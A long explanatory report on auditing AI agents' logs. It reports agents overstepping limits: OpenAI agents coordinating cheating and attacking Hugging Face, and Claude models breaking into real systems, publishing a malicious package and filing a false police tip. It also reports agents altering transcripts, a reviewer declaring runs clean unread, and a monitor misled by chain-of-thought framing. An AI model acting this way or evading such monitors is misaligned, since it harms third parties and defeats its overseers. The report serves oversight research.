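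Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a real example of a gap in coverage. The company had reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests run in an outside company's environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began the investigation that uncovered the incidents after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and it has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its agents. Anthropic does not say whether a larger sample would have caught the incidents earlier, but by the rule of three, a sample is likely to miss incidents this rare.

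### Automated reviewers and false alarms

An automated reviewer, an AI model or program that reads transcripts and flags some for attention, can cover every run. But because nearly all runs are fine, most of its flags can be false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and the reviewer flags 90% of the bad runs and, by mistake, 1% of the good ones. In 50 days the purchasing agent completes 100,000 runs, ten of them bad. The reviewer catches nine of the bad runs and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Staff receive about 20 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of all flags are real.

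Better detection would hardly change this. If the automated reviewer caught all ten bad runs, about 1% of its flags would be real. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| False-alarm rate | False flags in 50 days | Real flags in 50 days | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The top row is still a big improvement on reading at random. At the *TRAIL* pace, two people could check 20 flagged runs a day and see nine of the ten bad runs. But they would have to stay alert through about 110 false alarms for each real one. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 when checking the simulated tasks it trains its models on. It was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on every automated flag. Some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed tasks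 stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

A second automated reviewer could check the first one's flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about eight real flags and ten false ones would remain after 50 days. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked several models to find the first mistake in 57 runs of a coding agent. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave the same answer in 52 of them, so a company that used one to check the other would gain little. Models from different generations disagreed about most runs, so it would be hard to know which one to believe.

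A detection rate can also be misleading on its own. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. Some of these faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A fairly small model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the fault-free versions just as often. It could not have detected the faults, because the text it saw was the same in both versions.

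When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these types and none of 100 fault-free runs. This suggests that an automated reviewer's instructions matter a great deal. But the support desk followed a script and was much simpler than a real purchasing department, and 100 runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Mohammadi's 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%, a rate that would mean about 70 false flags a day at the manufacturer. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a false flag, and it would have to know that all of them were fault-free.

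### How well AI models find errors in transcripts

The 90% and 1% above are invented. Most published evidence measures something slightly different, which is whether a model can locate where a run went wrong. Early scores were low. Deshpande and colleagues asked models to give the type and location of 841 errors that their annotators had marked. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the web research transcripts and 5% on the longer software transcripts. Scores fell as transcripts grew, and three of the eight models could not process the software transcripts.

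*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. By August 2026, a method described in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the decisive step in 55.2% of the runs from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones. Much of the gain seems to come from better models. Claude Opus 5, the model used with that method, reached 42.4% and 25.9% without it, by going through the transcript step by step.

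These scores understate how useful a model would be to a human reviewer, who doesn't need the exact step. In *DeFA* (2026), a model reading step by step found the exact step in 27% of the Who&When runs but came within three steps in 61%. Getting that close in a transcript with hundreds of steps would save the reviewer most of the reading.

Scores can also overstate a program's ability. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that they may reflect where the labelled errors tend to occur rather than any understanding of the run. *RecordRoute* (2026), for example, trained a program to locate errors and tested it on types of agent software that were not in its training data. Across all runs, the program was right 49.0% of the time, while always naming the last step was right 49.4% of the time. The program did better, averaging 55%, when each type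 of software counted equally.

How researchers obtain the errors also makes a large difference. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the collection's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew for certain which error caused the failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the collection's single-agent runs because models' performance on them is "nearly saturated".

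Models are much worse at finding mistakes that agents make on their own than errors inserted on purpose. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in real runs of up to 200 steps, then tested whether six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find it. The best score was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on general computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. One likely reason is that an inserted error stands out in an otherwise sound run, while natural mistakes often follow one another. Rahman and colleagues found that after one wrong step, the next was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The low scores may be mostly due to a lack of training on this task, since a small model that they trained on the human labels did better than all six and also worked in a scientific field it had not seen before.

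Shen and colleagues question whether the human labels identify the right thing. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent from various points in each run, and counted how often it went on to succeed. The agent had effectively lost the task at the point where its chance of success dropped most. When asked to find the first mistake in these runs, four OpenAI models named that point in only 7 of 188 answers. About two thirds of the steps they picked had not reduced the agent's chances. Five of the ten human labels that the researchers tested were also at such steps, so the human annotator was not clearly better. A reviewer who follows a flag may therefore find a visible symptom, such as an error message, when the bad decision came much earlier or later.

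Shen and colleagues also gave the models ten successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of them, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the same pages as the human annotator, reported none. Some of these reports may have been correct, since an agent can make a mistake and recover. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. The sample was also very small, and its runs came from tasks that the agent often failed. But if an automated reviewer flagged close to 80% of successful purchases, the manufacturer's staff would still have to read most of the log.

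### Auditing whole records

*EAIR* comes closer to the overseer's job, because its automated reviewer gets the full record of a group of agents and has to decide whether anything went wrong. Ma and colleagues ran the reviewer on 100 records from their own simulations. The failure that the simulation was designed to produce had occurred in 44 of these, and the reviewer reported a problem in all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56.

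Some of those 33 were certainly real. In one, an agent told a customer that a price guarantee was in place, although the records contained no sign that anyone had applied it. Ma and colleagues describe four such cases in detail, but they picked ones that were easy to trace. A second AI model reviewed all the extra findings and judged every one to be supported. The simulated companies may have been full of unplanned problems, or the second model may have been too lenient. It is hard to tell without a human check of every finding, so the automated reviewer's false-alarm rate could be very high or very low.

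Ma and colleagues then tried the automated reviewer on 100 outside traces from a public collection that covers seven kinds of agent software. It reported one finding in each of 29 traces and none in the other 71. In a common pattern, one agent expressed a doubt or left a check unfinished, and the next agent treated the matter as settled. All 95 pieces of evidence it cited were exact quotations from actual steps. A correct quotation makes a finding easy to check, but the finding can still be wrong. Ma and colleagues did not compare the findings with any independent list of the faults in those traces, so the study gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Most of the traces were also short, with a median of 15 steps.

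Findings that are easy to check still help a lot when someone has 20 flags to review. In the first set of records, 80 of the 81 findings had evidence that a reader could look up in full. When Ma and colleagues gave the same model a short prompt and let it write freely, only 42 of its 87 findings had such evidence.

Machines can audit logs this long more easily than people can. An average automated audit read about 304,000 tokens and took just over seven minutes. At that rate, auditing every one of the manufacturer's runs would take about 610 million tokens a day, twice as many as its agent adds to the log, and roughly ten audits running in parallel around the clock. Giving the automated reviewer a simple map of which agents and tools had exchanged messages reduced the text it read by 22%, and it still found all 44 failures. Reid and colleagues recommend such maps for human reviewers too,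 along with structured summaries of what one agent hands to the next.

An automated reviewer may also report a clean run without having read the records. When Ma and colleagues used Grok 4.20 for the same audits, it found only 18 of the 44 failures. Its own log showed that it missed failures because it had requested the records, waited less than a second, and declared the run clean before they arrived. Nearly all of its reports were still in the correct format. An operator who relies on automated reviewers therefore has to check the reviewers' logs too, although a program can easily look for this particular fault.

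Reid and colleagues suggest testing the people who oversee agents by slipping known failures into their work and counting how many they catch. The same test works for automated reviewers, and the rule of three applies again. If the reviewers catch all 44 failures, their miss rate is below about 7%. To put it below 1%, the manufacturer would have to plant 300 bad runs and its reviewers would have to catch every one. Even then, the result would cover only faults that someone thought to plant. Models find inserted errors much more easily than natural ones, so the miss rate on real faults would probably be higher.

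## Investigations that had to search the full record

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic learned that agents in their security tests had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had stored the transcripts, so they had much of the record an investigator would ask for. It still took weeks, and a great deal of reading by AI models, to establish what the agents had done. Anthropic had to correct its first account twice, once because its search had missed an incident and once because it had trusted the reasoning in the transcripts too much.

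### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. Perhaps a third of the exercises were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, mostly about ways to cheat, on a board they had improvised. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

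Much of the public evidence about the agents' conduct comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chains of thought, and from a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files that agents had split up to post.

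The investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million, the full set was 2.6 billion tokens, or nearly 2 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 130,000 hours to read them, or about 65 years of eight-hour working days.

The messages were also hard to understand. One of the first on the board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". METR could tell from the transcript of the agent that posted it that the agent was asking for ideas because the flaw it had to exploit had no useful effect. But the investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" in later messages was a stage in a joint project. They learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had directed much of the cheating.

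### How complete the records were

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so someone had to choose which transcripts the investigators would see. The set of transcripts grew over three visits, and the investigators' conclusions changed as it grew.

| Visit | Records available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. The full message board arrived late on the last day. | The investigators were too unsure how OpenAI had assembled the data to draw confident conclusions. |
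| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all, and the full board | They found that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | They could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it. |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To check their coverage, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then ran a simpler search for the board's location in its software, which returned 1,196 transcripts.

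With the enlarged set, the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent whose transcript they had. They could therefore be 95% confident that the set covered at least about 95% of the messages. Other companies could use the same test if they have a second record to compare with the log. The manufacturer, for example, could pick 100 orders from its accounts and check that it has a transcript for each. But because the investigators' test started from messages on the board, it could not have revealed an agent that misbehaved without ever writing there.

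Even the transcripts that the investigators had were incomplete. The agents' isolated computing environments sometimes restarted and lost the most recent history, and some transcripts stopped early. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board did not include, although this was probably a small share of the total.

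The transcripts did not give the time of each action either, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times soon enough. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the time. In a test against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but estimates could be off by hours when an agent rarely checked the time. Timestamps like those in the bearings transcript would have made the estimates unnecessary.

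### Using AI models as readers

The investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which the company provided free, or about $300 a transcript. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through 2.6 billion tokens would take less than seven minutes.

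METR made twelve such passes, each looking for one kind of behaviour. The model went through every transcript in segments, listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, and rated each from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then studied the highest-rated entries, along with some random ones, and reported its findings. One pass looked for agents that had considered warning a human about the hacking. It reduced billions of tokens to ten entries, which a person could check in an afternoon. Between three and six of them were real examples, and none of those agents had actually warned anyone.

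The AI agents' analysis was shorter than the original record, which nobody could read, but it still ran to well over a thousand pages. It was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve passes.

METR also noticed some serious errors late. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent using stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR expects that it missed other errors, and thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

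GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved were based on it, and the rest on an internal research model. METR did not catch any lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed them. Another developer's model might have been safer, but using one would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's unredacted transcripts to a competitor.

The findings about who wrote each message are fairly reliable, because both records had to agree. The findings about the agents' motives are less certain. An AI agent classified 97 of 100 attackers as interested in how the scoring worked, but the investigators had no time to examine the classifications in detail.

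### What OpenAI withheld from the public

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it showed the investigators were unredacted, and they saw no sign to the contrary. The private version of their report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the public version. METR paraphrased many of the others and marked them as paraphrases. It left out at least one because the investigators were not sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

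OpenAI also removed some quantities, including details of the transcripts' size, the budgets it gave the agents, and how often their environments restarted. A chart of the restarts carries a warning that METR may have rounded the counts in a way it deliberately does not describe. Some background on how OpenAI trained and used the internal model is also missing.

According to METR, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust METR on this. METR took no payment apart from the free credits, which is some reassurance, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Under the agreed scope, OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered, and the inquiry did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or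 the quality of its own investigation.

Outside researchers cannot check most of the AI agents' readings for themselves, even though the investigators describe those agents as unreliable. The limits on disclosure do not mean that OpenAI hid something damaging, and the excerpts it did allow are unflattering.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company started the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three by the next day. In each, Claude was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

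The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample would have needed about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Anthropic also could not rely on the victims to report the incidents, since the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected anything.

In a September assessment, Anthropic disclosed that this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, about three months before the earliest one it had reported. Anthropic had used an "agentic search", which generally means that an AI agent decides where to look instead of applying one fixed test to every transcript. It attributes this choice to the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Such an agent can skip a whole group of files, and its list of findings will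 look the same as if it had searched the group and found nothing.

Anthropic's staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. OpenAI had also learned how incomplete its first selection was because outsiders asked how the company had chosen it. Neither company had noticed the gap in its records before it had to share them.

Anthropic then cast a much wider net. It gathered roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its in-house security testers, many tests unrelated to hacking, and runs from the training of its models. The search had two stages:

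- Stage one looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. A simple program can do this without understanding the text. This stage passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.
- In stage two, Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It identified the four known incidents again and found no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage made the search about 50 times smaller, but it still left too many transcripts for people to review. At half an hour each, a pace that Deshpande and colleagues' annotators managed on shorter transcripts, one person would need about 2,300 working years to review 9.2 million.

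The result is good evidence that break-ins like the first four were rare, but weaker evidence that there were no others. Anthropic already knew about those four, and finding them again is an easy test. A reviewer that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

The second stage also used a Claude model to judge other Claude models, and Anthropic found that this can fail. It tested one of its regular monitors, which uses Claude to read transcripts after the event, on three of the incidents. In the most serious one, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions and would probably have missed the incident. The agent's chain of thought repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

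Removing the reasoning every time could cause the monitor to miss harm. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised flags only because the agent had written about the harm it was causing, and the actions alone did not trigger any. An operator that has the resources should probably have its automated reviewer read each important transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its account of what Claude believed

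In its July report, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. By 31 August, Anthropic was less sure and suspected "motivated reasoning", in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. In September, Anthropic withdrew the original claim and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements.

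The most worrying evidence came from Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems had installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model described the environment as a simulation in its chain of thought.

Anthropic showed the outputs that the model had received from its tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. It was evidently capable of recognising these signs, but the earlier part of the run had biased how it read later outputs.

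Anthropic also restarted the model from a point just before it committed to publishing the package, and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of restarts in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of restarts either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. If the model had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour more.

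Anthropic's revised view is that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless, but it does not conclude that the model was lying. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it warns that the model's answers to follow-up questions depended on how the questions were worded.

The July account was a natural reading of the transcripts, but testing doubts about it properly required questioning and restarting the model, which someone who has only the log cannot do. METR could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The manufacturer could be in the same position if the model's developer had retired the version that placed a disputed order, and would then have to rely on the suppliers' quotes.

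### Misconduct that nobody had thought to look for

The successful searches in both cases began with a known sign. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic knew to look for test runs that had reached the internet, and OpenAI knew the location of the message board. A sign like this makes it manageable to search even 481 million transcripts. If the manufacturer learned that supplier B had been hiding instructions to AI agents in its quotes, it could likewise search months of transcripts for those instructions.

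There is much less reason to think that such a search would uncover an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. Agents in the Hugging Face case had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, but METR's first search for deception missed the alterations. The investigators wrote a search for this specific behaviour only after coming across examples during follow-up work. This second search found most of the cases they report but missed several others they knew about. They also asked an AI agent to look through the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, although it did find some real conflicts between agents.

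Misconduct is also hard to search for when it looks like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
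- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. They therefore do not contradict its September statement that it had found nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason.

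*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, so detection took at most 81 days. Because the police heard about it from Anthropic, the timeline suggests that the company found the case in its own records and was not responding to a complaint.

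Searching for web addresses would have helped little here, because every run of this task involved real websites. Web agents also routinely fill in forms. To see the problem, a reviewer had to notice what the form was for and that the information was false. A false statement in one of the hundreds of messages that the manufacturer's agent sends to suppliers would be just as hard to find.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since removed live web access from its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites during those tests even if nobody reads the transcripts, but it isn't an option for a purchasing agent that has to contact suppliers.

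## Finding the confidential material in a log

A company can search its own log without removing the confidential parts, but before it shows a transcript to anyone else, it has to work out which parts are confidential, whose secrets they are and who would be harmed if they were disclosed. Even one bearings order involves the secrets of five organisations (the manufacturer, its three suppliers and the model's developer), as well as personal data about the people who took part.

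### What each entry gives away

Only one of the eight entries in the bearings transcript carries a confidentiality notice, but most of the others also reveal sensitive information. The instruction names three suppliers and gives the €10,000 approval limit. A dishonest supplier who knew the limit could keep every order just below it so that no buyer looked at the price. The first reasoning entry shows that stock will last nine days. A supplier could use this to judge how badly the manufacturer needs bearings and charge more for fast delivery.

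Supplier B's price of €3.10 per bearing appears in only one entry, but anyone could still calculate it if it were hidden there, by dividing the €12,400 order total in three later entries by the 4,000 bearings ordered. The agent's remark that B is cheapest also reveals that A and C quoted more.

The rest of the transcript probably contains more confidential material. Suppose the agent looked up its terms with supplier B (a 4% rebate on large annual purchases and 60 days to pay), noted that it could pay up to €3.60 a bearing, and logged in to supplier C's ordering site with a password. The table lists what a reviewer would have to look for.

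| Material | Whose secret it is | Whom its release would harm |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier names | The manufacturer's, and sometimes the supplier's | The manufacturer, whose rivals learn where it buys |
| Quotes (€3.10 each) | Supplier B's, which the manufacturer has promised to protect | Supplier B, because A and C can undercut it and other customers can demand the same price |
| Discounts (4% rebate) | Supplier B's and the manufacturer's | Supplier B, for the same reasons, and the manufacturer if B then withdraws the rebate |
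| Maximum price (€3.60) | The manufacturer's | The manufacturer, because suppliers can quote just below it |
| Contract terms (60 days to pay) | Both parties' | Both, in negotiations with other companies |
| Employee names | Usually nobody's trade secret, but personal data under the GDPR | The employee, and the employer if a fraudster impersonates them |
| Passwords | The owner of the account or system | The owner, and anyone whose data the system holds |
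| System layout (tool names, server addresses, error messages) | The manufacturer's or its software supplier's | The manufacturer, if an attacker uses it to plan a break-in |
| Chain of thought | Partly the developer's | The developer, if rivals train on it, and the manufacturer, whose plans it describes |

The manufacturer may reveal its own maximum price, but only supplier B can waive the confidentiality of B's quote. The harm from disclosure also varies in how long it lasts. A stolen password is useless once someone has changed it, and a quote for bearings may be worth little to a rival after a year, but an employee's name stays attached to whatever the log records about them.

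### Passwords in one developer's logs

Passwords and access tokens are among the easier secrets for a program to find, because many have a fixed format. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched for them in every transcript that the coding agent VS Code Copilot left on Khan's workstation between April and October 2026. The transcripts covered 45 sessions and contained 102,233 records. The program looked for the formats of common access tokens, the headers of private keys, and lines that set a password.

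It found credential-like strings in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. These included 208 high-confidence matches, which were copies of five tokens that each appeared about 40 times on average. Some of the other strings may have been harmless, such as a line that sets a password to a placeholder. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were instructions typed by a person. The rest were the agent's own messages (654) and the details it passed to its tools (628). Telling staff not to paste passwords into their instructions would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, because an agent that has seen a password may repeat it many times.

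Khan and K S also built a filter that runs before anything reaches permanent storage. It keeps a fixed list of fields, such as the type of action and whether it succeeded, and drops the text of instructions, messages, reasoning, commands and tool outputs. The filtered record, which they call a ledger, contained no credential-like strings and took up 15.2 MB, compared with 76.1 MB for the original transcripts.

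The check was almost certain to find zero leftover credentials, because the ledger stores none of the text where people and agents write passwords. It also relied on known patterns, so it could have missed a password in an unusual format. The ledger does record that an agent edited a file and whether anyone tested the result, which is what Khan and K S wanted to know. But the manufacturer could not use it, or any other log without full text, to find out whether B's quote was the lowest.

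All the transcripts came from one developer and one product, and Khan and K S warn that rates will differ elsewhere, so a third of purchasing runs won't necessarily contain credentials. But the study shows that secrets can end up in transcripts of ordinary work. The researchers kept their transcripts private partly for that reason, and wrote that the exposed credentials had to be replaced. The manufacturer's agent produces over ten times as much text in a day as these transcripts contain.

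Confidential prices are much harder to find than passwords. A program can pick out "€3.10", but the format does not show whether the figure is a confidential quote, a public list price or a delivery charge. To identify the confidential ones, someone has to know which agreement covers which email.

### What confidentiality agreements and trade secret law require

The manufacturer's agreement with supplier B is a contract, so the manufacturer must keep to it even if the price is not a trade secret. Such agreements usually limit who may see the information and for what purpose, and often make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. The manufacturer's three agreements may have different terms. If B's agreement allows only employees who need the price to place orders to see it, the manufacturer needs B's permission before it shows the transcript to an outside researcher.

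A breach could even occur before anyone asks to see the log, because when the agent reads B's email, the text normally goes to the company that hosts the model. Vinti and Choy (2026), two lawyers at the US firm Proskauer Rose, point out in their guide *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* that most organisations use hosted models and that the host may retain the inputs and outputs. They recommend contracts that forbid the host from training on this material and let the customer demand its deletion. Some hosts also promise that none of their staff will read it, or that they will store nothing. Storing nothing protects secrets well, but leaves the host with no record for an investigator to consult.

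Trade secret law provides a second form of protection. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), whose rules EU countries must write into their national laws, has a very similar test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

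Supplier B's quote could well pass both tests. B shares it only under an agreement and marks it as confidential, and A and C would profit from knowing it. The directive mentions information on customers and suppliers among the things businesses protect this way. A price from B's public catalogue would fail, because anyone can look it up. A collection of facts can also be a secret even when the individual facts are not. Each delivery date in the log may be trivial, but six months of them could show a rival how fast the manufacturer's production is growing.

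What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. The law firm Winston & Strawn notes in its guide *EU Trade Secrets Directive* that the directive does not list the necessary steps. A company that cannot show it took any may lose its protection. Vinti and Choy argue that companies now have to control what AI agents may retrieve, combine and store, as well as what employees type. They list "leaky logs" as a common failure, in which monitoring and backup systems keep trade secrets for much longer than anyone intended. They advise companies to mask sensitive fields where they can and to audit their logs and backups regularly.

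If half the company can open the log, a court may therefore decide that the manufacturer never took reasonable measures to protect its own secrets, such as its maximum prices. If supplier B's prices leak from the same log, B may sue. The directive makes it unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The US definition of misappropriation likewise covers disclosure by someone who knew, or had reason to know, that they had acquired the secret under a duty of secrecy.

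In both the US and the EU, these rules also apply to people who never signed anything. Someone who receives a leaked secret can be liable for using it or passing it on if they should have realised that it came from a person who was breaking a duty. Damages can be very large. Vinti and Choy cite a 2025 California case in which the court awarded the fuel company Propel Fuels $604.9 million after finding that Phillips 66 had examined the business for a possible takeover and then wilfully misappropriated its trade secrets. A leaked bearings quote would be worth far less, but like Propel's secrets, it is information that one company showed another for a limited purpose.

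The directive allows any disclosure that EU or national law requires, so a supplier could not use it to stop the manufacturer from answering a regulator's binding demand. This does not settle what the regulator may then do with the transcript.

### When a US agency holds the log

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). If the manufacturer gave transcripts to an agency investigating its agent, a competitor or a journalist could request them. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information obtained from someone else.

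The leading case on the meaning of "confidential" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. Lower courts applied a test under which information was confidential only if its release was likely to cause "substantial competitive harm". The trial judge accepted that rivals could make some use of the figures but did not think the harm would be substantial, so he ordered the department to release them.

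The Supreme Court rejected that test because it does not appear in the statute. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The shops met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether an assurance is always required.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* fills this gap for agencies with a series of questions. If the company that submitted the information does not normally keep it private, it is not confidential. If the company does keep it private and the agency expressly or implicitly promised confidentiality, it is confidential. If the agency promised nothing, the information is still confidential unless there were signs when the company submitted it that the agency would publish it. The manufacturer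 would therefore be wise to get a written assurance before sending anything.

Even so, the company may have to show some harm. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency may generally withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2022) applied this requirement to Exemption 4. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, explains that the harm must be competitive but need not be substantial. Releasing Supplier B's current price would probably cause such harm, while releasing a three-year-old price might not.

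Agencies also have to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so they can't withhold a whole transcript because it contains one confidential price. An official who removed "€3.10" but released the order total would accidentally reveal the price. In the food stamp case, the Department of Agriculture alerted the retailers, and their trade association took over the appeal. Supplier B, however, might not be alerted, because the agency would have got B's price from the manufacturer.

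### How published prices can weaken competition

Suppose supplier A quoted €3.40 for the bearings and supplier C €3.55. B would normally have to keep its next quote low in case a rival undercut it, but if it has read the log, it can ask for €3.39 and still beat A's last price. That would cost the manufacturer another €1,160 on 4,000 bearings. Regular publication could also help all three suppliers keep prices high, because each would see at once when another had cut its price and could match it, so none would gain much by cutting first.

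Denmark's competition authority ran into this problem in 1993, when it began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete. It hoped this would increase competition. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard reported in 1997 that average prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20% within a year. They considered an economic upturn and a shortage of capacity as explanations, and concluded that publishing the prices had probably reduced competition.

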